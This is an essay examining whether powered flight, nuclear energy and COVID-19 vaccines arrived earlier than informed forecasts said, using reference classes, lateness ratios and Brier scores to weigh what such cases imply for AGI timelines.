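# Technologies That Arrived Faster Than Forecast, and What They Imply for AI Timelines

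## The argument from past hype and the reply to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. This is roughly the definition in Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), though people still argue over the details. Researchers have been guessing when AGI will arrive since the 1950s, and one common argument for a late date is that heavily promoted inventions tend to disappoint. The usual reply is that some inventions arrived well before informed people expected them. Common examples include powered flight, the COVID-19 vaccines, protein structure prediction (working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence) and the smartphone. Fisher and Severini think much of the disagreement over AI's future is about how technology changes over time more than about the machines themselves.

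A careful forecast of when AGI will arrive, or *AGI timeline*, spreads probability over many years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050, 50% by 2081 and 75% by 2100. These were generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports these figures along with those of superforecasters at the company Good Judgment, who gave 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The two groups' numbers can't be compared directly because they used different definitions of AGI, and both groups answered before ChatGPT came out. Their forecasts still show that a timeline includes both a median date and a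 chance of early arrival, and that either can change without the other.

### The argument

The argument from past hype is that technologies with loud promoters usually arrive later than promised, or matter less when they come. AGI has loud promoters, so the dates they give are probably too early, and it is sensible to push them back. The usual examples are fusion power, self-driving cars and the predictions of the first AI researchers. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) describes AI's past as a repeating cycle in which apparent breakthroughs lead to confident predictions and heavy investment, and disappointment then leads to a loss of funding.

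*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, is about as forceful a statement of this argument as any. Brooks goes through expert systems, molecular nanotechnology, the metaverse and Hyperloop, and complains that the world sees far more extraordinary hype than extraordinary technology. He argues that people watch a research result and jump straight to its effect on the economy, skipping the decades of engineering and selling in between. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made in all of his examples.

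In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) revisits 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. None of the 18 that had come due had come true.

That result, 0 out of 18, is a *base rate*: the share of past cases that turned out a given way. The set of cases behind it is a *reference class*, meaning cases similar enough to a new one to predict from. Forecasting from such a record is taking the *outside view*, whereas the inside view starts from the details of the case at hand. (Eighteen promises about a single technology are a rather thin class, incidentally. If self-driving is hard, all eighteen fail together.)

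The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the method in 1979 to correct for optimism. The forecaster picks a set of similar past cases and uses their outcomes to adjust the expert's estimate. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), Bent Flyvbjerg describes a statistical version, which moves the best guess toward the average of those cases and widens the range of uncertainty toward the range of their outcomes.

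People who argue from past hype correct for the average delay but tend to overlook the variation around it. If promoted technologies run late on average, the middle of the AGI timeline should move later. But if they also vary a great deal, the timeline should get wider, and a wide enough timeline can put more probability on the next few years than a narrow one centred on the same date. So even a sceptic's own reference class doesn't automatically justify confidence that AGI is far off.

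Another limit is that the discount applies only to promoters' forecasts. This *overhype prior* is the starting assumption that a much-promoted technology will come later, or matter less, than its promoters say. If a forecaster has already discounted promoters' claims and arrived at 2081, that date doesn't need to be discounted again for the same reason.

### The reply

Everything so far depends on which cases go into the reference class, and the method offers little help in choosing them. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) notes that Kahneman and Tversky gave no instructions for building a class beyond using similar cases. People still dispute which class AGI belongs to. One requirement is fairly clear, though. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a guide to the method for planners, says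 the class should include both successful and unsuccessful past projects, so that the planner considers the full range of outcomes.

The sceptic's list breaks this rule. Hyperloop, the metaverse and expert systems are on it because they disappointed, and a class built only from disappointments will have a disappointment rate of 100% whatever the actual history of technology. The reply is that technologies that arrived earlier than forecast belong in the class too. This reply claims only that the past was more mixed than the list suggests, not that AI is special, so it doesn't make the "this time is different" mistake that Brooks warns about.

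People make the reply in two strengths, and they often slide from one to the other.

The weak form is that technologies sometimes arrive earlier than forecast, so nobody should rule it out. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord says that confident dismissals by eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology "but not to bet our lives against it". *Failures in technology forecasting?* (Michael Aird, 2020) quotes this passage and agrees with it. The weak form needs very little evidence. In a comment under Aird's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes a rough estimate that if only 100 technological advances count as important, and two of them, aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, took almost the whole world by surprise, then the next important one has at least a 2% chance of doing the same. It is hard to put the chance at zero, even if one disputes the figure of 100 or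 whether both cases were such surprises.

The weak form changes little because it refutes only the claim that AGI *cannot* come soon. The XPT superforecasters never claimed that, since they gave AGI a 21% chance of arriving by 2050.

The strong form of the reply holds that technologies often arrive earlier than forecast, so discounting AI forecasts because of past hype is wrong. If true, this would make the median date in an AI timeline earlier. A few examples cannot show that it is true, because the discount is based on an average, which can hold despite exceptions. Establishing it requires counting early and late arrivals in a set of technologies chosen without regard to how memorable they are.

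Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer usually cited on this side, claims in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that very often key technologies "still seem decades away, five years before they show up". "Very often" is a strong claim for an essay that relies mainly on flight and nuclear energy. But he also says that people called flight decades away when it really was decades away, and that the two situations feel the same from the inside. If he is right, an expert's forecast of "fifty years" tells us little about the date, and the technology could arrive much sooner or much later. That is a reason to widen a timeline but not, on its own, to move its middle estimate earlier.

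Yudkowsky argues that outsiders would tend to be surprised because the best-informed people in a field determine when a breakthrough comes, whereas most of those predicting it have average knowledge and judge by how hard the problem feels with present tools. Gwern Branwen, in *Technology Forecasting*, adds that pessimists focus on one route to a technology and show that it is blocked, when only one of many routes has to be open. Both mechanisms are plausible, but their plausibility does not show how often they outweigh the promoters' optimism.

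A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay warned against reading too much into any one surprise. If someone rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up, the expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 just before the roll that ends the game. A person who always forecasts 20 more rolls is therefore making no mistake, yet about 40% of the time the 1 will come within ten rolls, half the forecast wait. If inventions come at all like that, good forecasters will see plenty of early arrivals and plenty of very late ones, so one early arrival can't show that the forecaster was biased.

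### What counts as arriving, and how early

"Arrival" can mean at least three events. A *first demonstration* shows that the thing can be done. A *usable product* is something people can buy or use for its purpose. *Mass adoption* comes when a large share of potential users use it. For self-driving cars, the first two came decades apart. In 1987 Brooks attended a talk that showed a self-driving car on a freeway outside Munich. San Francisco got something like an ordinary taxi service without drivers in 2024. Mass adoption hasn't happened. Brooks estimates that Waymo, Google's self-driving company, may run about 4,000 cars in the city, a tiny fraction of the cars there.

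He estimates that a new research idea generally takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically takes another twenty or more to spread, and that a technology has to be used at scale for over fifty years before it reshapes the economy. These figures matter for the hype argument because most AGI timelines give a date for the first of the three events, the point at which AI *can* match people across most cognitive work. The slow adoption of earlier technologies is poor evidence about that date, though it is good evidence about what happens afterward.

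The *lateness ratio* is the actual wait for something divided by the forecast wait. A ratio below 1 means it came early, and a ratio above 1 means it came late. If a forecast gives probabilities, the natural date to use is the one by which the probability reaches 50%. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a 1957 talk in which the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, after forty years rather than ten, so the ratio is 4.

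Driverless taxis arrived earlier than Brooks forecast. On 1 January 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032, fourteen years away. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. The service took six years instead of fourteen, a ratio of about 0.43. Since 2032 was the *earliest* year he allowed, a ratio based on his central guess could only be lower.

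Except that he doesn't count it as an arrival. Remote staff help the cars out of trouble, and his prediction was about cars that need no such help. By that stricter standard the wait is still running, and there is no ratio to compute yet. (The same difficulty affects every technology that hasn't come: the ratio has a floor, which rises each year, and no value.)

The executives who promised self-driving cars were much too optimistic, but Brooks was too pessimistic if the service is judged by how it looks to a passenger. Sceptics compare arrival dates with promoters' forecasts, while people replying to them use doubters' forecasts. The same technology can easily be late by the first measure and early by the second, so the claim that it "came early" is meaningless unless we know whose forecast it beat.

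### A test for fast arrivals

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observes that most arguments about long-range forecasts are anecdotal, with each side listing the apparent successes or failures that support its view. To be more than an anecdote, a fast-arrival case needs a forecast that someone informed made before the event, with a date or a probability, about a milestone that others can check.

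The words *before the event* exclude surprise that people report only afterwards, even if it is honest. Brooks says he was astonished by the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from 46 in its first eight years to a total of 582 eight years later. But he also says he had made no specific prediction about it, so there is no forecast to divide by.

The phrase *someone informed* excludes people who hadn't heard the news. According to Yudkowsky, esteemed intellectuals were still calling heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wright brothers flew, which is evidence of how slowly news travelled.

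Requiring a checkable milestone rules out more forecasts than one might expect. Muehlhauser found a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true depends on what "wide access" means. The internet's ancestors gave thousands of people access in one decade, but access for millions or billions came only in a later one. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

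Famous quotations dismissing a technology do badly on this test because they typically call it impossible or absurd without giving a date or probability. Their scornful tone is also a poor guide to the probability the speaker had in mind. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when asked what he meant, he said ten percent. The Wright brothers' best-known pessimistic prediction, that men would not fly for fifty years, comes from a speech Wilbur Wright gave in 1908, after they had flown. Some quotations may not be real. Aird checked the first and last entries on a popular list of experts dismissing flight. He confirmed the first, but found the last only on inspirational pages that gave no source.

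One commenter under Aird's post objected that there are too many ways to excuse a bad prediction as not "serious", and that the famous bad predictions are probably no sloppier than the average expert forecast of the twentieth century. This is a fair worry, and the only remedy is to fix the test in advance and apply it to both sides. Sceptics' favourite quotations fail it too. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied saying it, and that the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in face-to-face service and in jobs that require flexible handling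 of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

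## Powered flight and nuclear energy: the evidence of famous quotations

Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first controlled, powered flights in a heavier-than-air machine on 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. People who argue that technologies can arrive early tend to start with this example, because so many eminent people had said that flight would take a very long time or never happen. Most of those remarks are weak evidence when read in full.

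### The million-year editorial

On 9 October 1903 an unsigned editorial in the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take from one million to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days later. (The title of EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, an article from the Experimental Aircraft Association, is the size of the error in days, going by the lower figure.)

Two days before the editorial, Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had tried to launch his full-size flying machine from a houseboat on the Potomac, and it had gone straight into the river. Much of the editorial makes fun of the crash and of the pilot's cork jacket. The full text, transcribed by the forum user AernaLingus, shows how the writer got the number. He or she supposes that evolution needs, "say", a thousand years to fit a bird with rudimentary wings for flight, and ten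 thousand years if the bird has no wings at all. The writer made up both figures, then jokingly multiplied them by a thousand on the grounds that a bird at least tries to fly while a machine is passive matter. By this calculation, mathematicians and mechanics might need one to ten million years.

The editorial's one serious argument is that no workshop can build a machine as exactly as the calculations require, and that flying leaves too little margin for error. Someone who jokes about ten million years presumably doesn't expect a flight within months, so the editorial is fair evidence of the mood after Langley's crash. But its argument gives no date, so we can't use it to measure how many years early the Wrights were.

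### Simon Newcomb's arguments

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of the day, did give reasons. His article *Is the Airship Coming?* (McClure's Magazine, September 1901) relied mainly on a law of scaling. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. Small machines therefore fly best, and Newcomb expected a watchmaker to build the first successful one, which would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying a man would require "some new metal or some new force".

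Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, a collection of dated quotations, includes a similar argument that the naturalist Joseph Le Conte had made in 1888. He argued that no flying animal weighs much more than 50 pounds and that no machine could do better than an animal, so a flying machine of 300 or 400 pounds was physically impossible. The machine the Wrights later flew weighed about twice that.

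The scaling law is correct, but it applies only while the design and the speed stay the same. Newcomb knew about both conditions. He wrote again on the subject in The Independent on 22 October 1903, and most of that article reappears in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). There he grants Alexander Graham Bell's point that one can change the model instead of enlarging it. He also grants that a flat surface can carry any weight if it moves fast enough. But he imagines a speed of several hundred feet per second, and asks how the pilot could ever stop without falling.

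The Wrights' longest flight on the first day lasted 59 seconds and covered over half a mile through the air, according to the history magazine American Heritage. Their airspeed was therefore about 30 miles an hour. Since they were flying into a strong wind, they crossed only 852 feet of sand, at about 10 miles an hour, which made stopping fairly easy.

Newcomb's other argument took an outside view. Mathematicians had tried since antiquity to square the circle, and it turned out to be impossible. He thought that, as an almost universal rule, people solve a problem that defeated their predecessors only by finding a means those predecessors had never conceived of. He dismissed the reply that we have seen many wonders, so nothing is impossible. His was an early form of the argument from past hype, and it has some merit. The rule arguably held even for flight, since Newcomb wrote about steam and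 electricity and the Wrights used a petrol engine.

He never gave a date. He thought people might discover natural forces in the twentieth century that would carry them between continents, and his "demonstration" of impossibility covered only long-distance flight with known materials and forces. He was certainly stubborn. The book containing that demonstration has a preface from June 1906, eight months after the Wrights had flown 24 miles, and The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) shows him still doubting that aviation had made much real progress.

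### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The quotation that seems hardest to dismiss is Wilbur Wright's statement that in 1901 he had told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. Great Aviation Quotes traces it to a speech he gave on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a medal from the Aéro Club de France, seven years after the conversation and nearly five years after the brothers' first powered flight.

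Other versions give different timeframes. *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur as recalling a prediction that men would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". The magazine Flying dates that recollection to a decade after the event. Orville remembered Wilbur saying on the way home that man would not fly within a thousand years.

There is no reason to doubt that Wilbur was gloomy. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, it had thrown him forward through the elevator, and they left Kitty Hawk in August thinking that they might give up. But his letters from before and after that summer are more hopeful. In September 1900 he told his father that once a machine was under proper control, "the motor problem will be quickly solved". In December 1902 he told a friend, George Spratt, that if the next large machine went well they would apply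 a motor to it. If he did say fifty years in August 1901, his estimate fell by decades in sixteen months. That would show how unstable an insider's forecast can be, but the evidence that he said it is his own later recollection.

### The promoters of flight

Anyone who read only these quotations would think that no informed person believed in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *A Legacy of Greatness* gives roughly that picture, and quotes the Washington Post as saying in 1897 that man can't fly. In the University of Houston's *The Hidden Wright Brothers*, John Lienhard cites the historian Roger Bilstein for the opposite view, that Americans at the turn of the century were utterly confident that aeroplanes were coming.

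Either side can find quotations to support its case. The physicist Lord Kelvin wrote in 1896 that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. The British engineer Worby Beaumont supposedly said in January 1900 that the present generation would not fly. But Kelvin was declining an invitation to join an aeronautical society, which existed because many capable people did have faith in other kinds of flight.

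Octave Chanute, an engineer in Chicago, was one of them. In his 1894 survey of the field, he called a successful flying machine "only dimly foreseen" but possible. Langley was another, and his work was much more public. After he flew an unmanned steam-powered model in 1896, the War Department gave him $50,000 for a machine that could carry a man. It crashed in front of the press on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. A congressman remarked that the only thing Langley ever made fly was government money, and the Boston Herald suggested that he try submarines.

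By 16 December 1903, flight had a famous promoter, public funding and two humiliating failures, and a sceptic would have had good grounds for putting the flying machine at the top of a list of overhyped technologies. Its promoters had also been wrong for a very long time. In 1809 the English pioneer George Cayley was "perfectly confident" that people would soon be travelling by air with their families and goods. By 1890 The Engineer, in New York, was complaining that people had been saying for at least a century that the day was at hand.

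The War Department's final report on Langley's project is less quotable than any of these remarks, but more accurate. It estimated that developing a practical flying machine along his lines would take experts years more work and thousands of dollars. The Wrights had a practical aeroplane two years later, and the Army received one in 1909 for $25,000.

### What the Wrights worked out between 1901 and 1903

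Most engineers who had looked at the problem thought the great obstacle was the engine, because no motor seemed light enough to lift its own weight and a plane's. Chanute said so on 18 September 1901 when he introduced Wilbur Wright to a Chicago audience, in remarks printed with Wright's *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901). The Wrights began instead with the problem of controlling the aircraft.

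Earlier glider pilots steered by swinging their bodies. American Heritage's *The First To Fly* compares the result to a leaning bicycle, because past a certain angle no shift of weight would bring the glider back. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died that way in 1896. In 1899 the Wrights thought of twisting the wings so that the low side met the air at a steeper angle and gained lift while the high side lost it. They added a small movable surface in front to control climbing and diving. In 1901 they found that the wing with more lift also had more drag, which could pull the nose round the wrong way. They fixed this in 1902 by fitting a vertical tail and making it movable.

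The second problem was lift. Experimenters calculated it with a formula that in modern notation is

L = k × S × V² × C

where L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet, V the airspeed in miles an hour, C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant for the pressure of air. The usual value of k was 0.005. The Wrights worked out from their glider trials that it was nearer 0.0033, which by itself removes a third of the expected lift. The rest of the shortfall had to lie in C.

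In the autumn of 1901, the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel. *The Beginning of Human Flight* describes how they had decided that the existing tables were too inaccurate to design with, so over the winter they tested more than a hundred miniature surfaces in the tunnel and tabulated the results for about fifty. They based the 1902 glider, which had longer and narrower wings, on those measurements, and it flew well.

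They then needed propellers, but found no usable theory for them. They treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral, so they could calculate its thrust from their own wind tunnel data.

The engine came last and was the least impressive part. An account in Flying (1913) says that it gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds and 12 after a minute, less than half of what a motor of its size should have produced. That was still enough to fly a machine that weighed 750 to 800 pounds with its pilot. Langley's engine gave about 52 horsepower, but his machine fell into the river twice. So by 1903, engine power was not what prevented flight, although most engineers had focused on it.

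An outsider had little chance of seeing this. The progress consisted of tables in a bicycle shop and glides on a remote beach. Wilbur's Chicago lecture came before the wind tunnel, and according to the editor's note to *The Wright Brothers Aeroplane* (Wright and Wright, 1908), the brothers' earlier accounts had given results without explaining how they got them. Langley's crashes were widely reported, so a careful newspaper reader would have become more pessimistic during the autumn of 1903. But Chanute, who visited the Wrights' camp that November, called their machine the most promising attempt yet.

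### From first flight to passenger service

The Wright brothers' first powered machine could not turn. *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown* (Kelly, 1955) describes their flights at a cow pasture outside Dayton, where Wilbur flew the first complete circle on 20 September 1904 (the article credits Orville by mistake). A reasonable date for the first practical aeroplane is 5 October 1905, when Wilbur flew 24 miles in 38 minutes.

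Hardly anyone noticed the flights. The brothers had invited reporters to the pasture in 1904, but the engine ran badly and the machine hopped only about sixty feet. After a second fruitless visit, the reporters never came back. Passengers on a nearby tram line later asked a Dayton paper why it wasn't covering the flights, and its city editor told Kelly that the staff hadn't believed it. Three weeks after the 24-mile flight, an Army board wrote to the Wrights that it would take no action until somebody produced a machine that could fly horizontally and carry an operator.

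Public recognition came on 8 August 1908, when Wilbur flew before a crowd near Le Mans in France. The first scheduled passenger airline to use aeroplanes opened in Florida on 1 January 1914, usually carried one passenger at a time, and closed within months. Daily flights between London and Paris began in August 1919. Lasting passenger service therefore came almost sixteen years after the first demonstration, and even the optimists had not expected much of it. Two weeks after the first flight, Chanute told an audience that flying machines would never be commercial carriers, citing the same scaling law as Newcomb. The Wrights themselves thought the machines would be useful mainly in war and for reaching inaccessible places, according to a newspaper item, *Another Hope Fading*.

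### Nuclear energy

*Atomic Transmutation* (1933) records that Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, opened a discussion at the British Association's meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. A press cable in the Otago Daily Times, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), reports that he dismissed as "moonshine" the hope of getting usable energy from splitting atoms. He too was answering promoters. *Illimitable Power* (1921), in the Evening Post, reports that a Professor Richardson told the same association in 1921 that atomic energy would be an illimitable source of power if anyone could control it.

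In a broadcast lecture, Rutherford made a narrower claim, that there was little prospect of getting power by the processes then in use. He was right about those processes. Physicists were firing particles at atoms, nearly all the particles missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

A different process, the chain reaction, changed the prospect. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read of Rutherford's speech in The Times and, by his own later account, was annoyed enough to look for a way round it. He thought of a neutron splitting an atom, which would release more neutrons that split further atoms. He applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work. In Berlin in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium splits, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. Enrico Fermi's team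 in Chicago ran the first reactor on 2 December 1942.

That was nine years and three months after Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. But he was talking about a source of power, and a nuclear plant first supplied a public electricity grid in 1954, at Obninsk in the Soviet Union, nearly twenty-one years after he spoke. He had named no date, so neither interval can be compared with a forecast.

Fermi's "ten percent" is more interesting because it is a probability. However, it comes to us through Szilard's recollections, and Fermi was estimating whether a chain reaction in uranium was possible, not when one would happen. The estimate was not necessarily a mistake either, since things with a ten percent chance should happen one time in ten. Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms also mentions a later remark by Fermi that nuclear power was fifty years off, but Yudkowsky adds that he had not kept the citation.

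### Which forecasts pass

The table below puts each quotation through the test for a fast-arrival case.

| Forecaster | Forecast | On record beforehand? | Date or probability? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Conte, 1888 | Flying machines are physically impossible | Yes | No | Fails |
| Kelvin, 1896 | No faith in anything but balloons | Yes | No | Fails |
| Beaumont, 1900 | The present generation will not fly | No original found | Roughly a generation | Fails unless one turns up |
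| Newcomb, 1901 and 1903 | Flight needs a new metal or force | Yes | No | Fails |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Not for fifty years | No, first known from 1908 | Yes | Fails |
| H. G. Wells, 1901 | A successful aeroplane, very probably before 1950 | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| New York Times, 1903 | One to ten million years | Yes | Only as a joke | Fails |
| War Department, 1903 | Years of further work | Yes | Too vague | Fails |
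| Rutherford, 1933 | Atomic power is moonshine | Yes | No | Fails |
| Fermi, 1939 | A ten percent possibility | No, a later recollection | A probability, no date | Fails |

Le Conte and Kelvin were plainly pessimistic, and they were wrong. Their remarks show that experts sometimes rule out things that later happen, but they don't show how early those things came.

The only clear pass comes from an enthusiast, the novelist H. G. Wells. He wrote in *Anticipations* (1901) that anyone who knew the work of Langley, Lilienthal and Chanute would expect a successful aeroplane to have "soared and come home safe and sound" long before 2000, and very probably before 1950. The circle flown in September 1904 seems a fair match for coming home, so the wait was about three years. If his middle estimate had been 1950, the lateness ratio would be 3/49, or 0.06. But "very probably" means his middle estimate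 was earlier. The ratio would be about 0.16 if it was 1920, and a third if it was 1910. Flight came later than he forecast only if he gave it even odds of happening before the autumn of 1904, which is hardly a natural reading of the sentence.

A less famous forecast about flight was too optimistic. In his letter *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright recalls that Archdeacon, Santos-Dumont and Ferber, three aviation pioneers working in France, had predicted that the French would surpass the Wrights' feats within three months. When Wright wrote, two years had passed and nobody had done it, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was already 8 and still rising.

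## COVID-19 vaccines: the evidence of recorded probabilities

Forecasters gave dates and probabilities for COVID-19 vaccine milestones month after month during 2020, whereas most of the famous remarks about flight gave no date. Anyone can check these milestones, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

Chinese authorities shared the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020. On 9 November the American drug company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech announced that their vaccine had worked in a large trial. Britain authorised it on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was shared, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed on 11 December. By 30 April 2021 between 105 and 115 million Americans were fully vaccinated, according to Good Judgment Open's *How many people will have been fully vaccinated against COVID-19* (2021). Counting from the release of the genome, it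 took about ten months to show that a vaccine worked, eleven to have a usable product, and fifteen or sixteen to reach something like mass adoption in the United States.

### What forecasters expected

On 25 May 2020, the superforecasters at Good Judgment saw only a 9% chance that the United States would have distributed enough "doses of FDA-approved Covid-19 vaccine(s) to inoculate 25 million people" by the end of March 2021, as reported in Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020). They gave a 34% chance by the end of September 2021 and 63% by the end of March 2022, leaving 37% for later or never.

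Good Judgment's published rules for later questions in the same series counted an emergency authorisation as approval and required two doses per person if the vaccine needed two. Under those rules the threshold was 50 million doses, which the country passed in early February 2021. If we interpolate linearly between the published figures, the forecast gave even odds of passing it by about January 2022. The wait was therefore a little over eight months instead of nineteen and a half, a lateness ratio of 0.43.

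As with Fermi's ten percent, one outcome doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, but it did score badly. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcome, and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (a complete miss). Splitting the forecast of 25 May into its four periods gives

0.91² + 0.25² + 0.29² + 0.37² ≈ 1.11

Someone who knew nothing and gave each period 25% would have scored 0.75. Yet the same group did very well on other pandemic questions. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) scores nine forecasts about reopening schools, sport, travel and Disney World, but not the vaccine forecast. Eight of the nine scored under 0.2.

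Vaccine experts also forecast dates that were too late. *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 28 experts in late June and early July 2020. Most were academics in Canada, and their median experience in the field was 25 years. Each gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date for three milestones. Their typical best guesses, listed in *McGill-CMU Study* (Kish, 2020), were that a field trial with at least 5,000 people would have results in March 2021, that people at highest risk could get a vaccine in March or April, and that the general public could get one in September or October.

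All three events came before even the experts' soonest dates, which were December 2020 for the trial, February 2021 for people at high risk and June 2021 for everyone else. The experts had also put a 40% chance on the first large trial failing to show a benefit, and a 30% chance on the first widely used vaccine ending up with a boxed warning, which the FDA uses for serious dangers. Neither happened, but both were sensible worries in June 2020, and they partly explain why the forecast dates were too late.

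Ordinary people predicted COVID-19 vaccine timelines about as well as experts did. In *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022) asked about 2,000 Americans and Canadians the same questions as the experts, and the public's median dates fell within three months of the experts'. Kane and colleagues add that the press, which cited early 2021 for a public vaccine, was more accurate than either group. Discounting that date as hype would have made a forecast less accurate.

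### Where the monthly panel was right

The most detailed record is *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, by McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu. They ran four monthly surveys from June to September 2020. In all, ten biomedical experts and eleven people ranked in the top 1% on the forecasting website Metaculus took part. Each person drew a probability curve over the possible dates, and the researchers averaged the curves with equal weights.

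At the end of June the pooled median forecast for a first approval in the United States or the European Union was May 2021, and a month later it was April. The August question covered only an emergency authorisation in the United States, and the median was February 2021. In September it was January, only about a month later than the actual authorisation, and McAndrew and colleagues reasonably count that forecast as accurate.

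The pool did well in other ways. Its 80% range for the date included December 2020 in every survey. Its median forecast was that the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine would prevent 55% of illness, and the reported figure was 61%. Its median date for full FDA approval was July 2021 in the August survey and October 2021 in the September one. The FDA fully approved the Pfizer vaccine between those dates, on 23 August 2021. On five of the six questions whose answers were known when the researchers wrote, the pool beat at least half of the individuals in it.

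The forecasts badly underestimated how well the vaccines would work. In June, they gave only a 12% chance that any vaccine would show 70% efficacy by 10 December. In August, the median forecast was that a vaccine with emergency authorisation would be 50% effective, but Pfizer's was 95% effective.

The improvement in timing is also less impressive than it looks. Between June and September the pool's error shrank from about five months to one, but the lateness ratio rose only from 0.51 to 0.67. Much of the gain came from having less time left to be wrong about. (The pool was changing as well. McAndrew, in *Consensus probabilistic predictions of the timing, efficacy, and safety*, shows that eight experts took part in June and three in September.)

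### Markets and a simulation

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, gave similar forecasts. *Will we have a COVID-19 vaccine this year?* (Kahn, 2020) reports that in mid-July the French market Hypermind put the chance of FDA approval in 2020 at slightly under one in three, and another market, Prediki, gave a one in five chance of a mass-produced vaccine before January. Vaccinations reached ten million people on 30 January 2021, but the median forecast for that milestone on Metaculus' public question *When will a vaccine targeted at the 2019 novel coronavirus (Covid-19)* was 8 September 2021, with a one in four chance of reaching it before 6 March.

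McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, asked 16 experts for the chances of success of different kinds of vaccine, then repeatedly simulated whether each candidate would pass its trials. Their forecast, published in October, gave a 50% chance of an approvable vaccine by the end of April 2021. The Center for Global Development's *When Will We Have a COVID-19 Vaccine?* also describes a run using very optimistic answers, in which the most likely month was January, but Britain authorised a vaccine even earlier.

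### The optimists and the official targets

Some people publicly expected a vaccine in 2020. Anthony Fauci, who led the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said in late May that there was a "good chance" of one by the end of the year. *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020) quotes him alongside a superforecaster who thought that timeline unrealistic and mid-2021 more likely. Pictet, a Swiss wealth manager, told clients in June that the probability of a vaccine in 2020 was 80%.

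Saloni Dattani, a doctoral student and forecaster, made the prediction closest to the superforecasters' own question. In August she argued that the United States would most likely have doses for 25 million people around February 2021, which was right to the month. In UnHerd (2020), she recalls also telling friends in May to expect an emergency authorisation by the end of the year. That may well be true, but like Wilbur Wright's fifty-year prediction, it is a private remark known from a later account. She also mentions a July report by McKinsey that reached the same conclusion, and an October prediction by the forecaster Jonathon Kitson that Britain would approve a vaccine in December.

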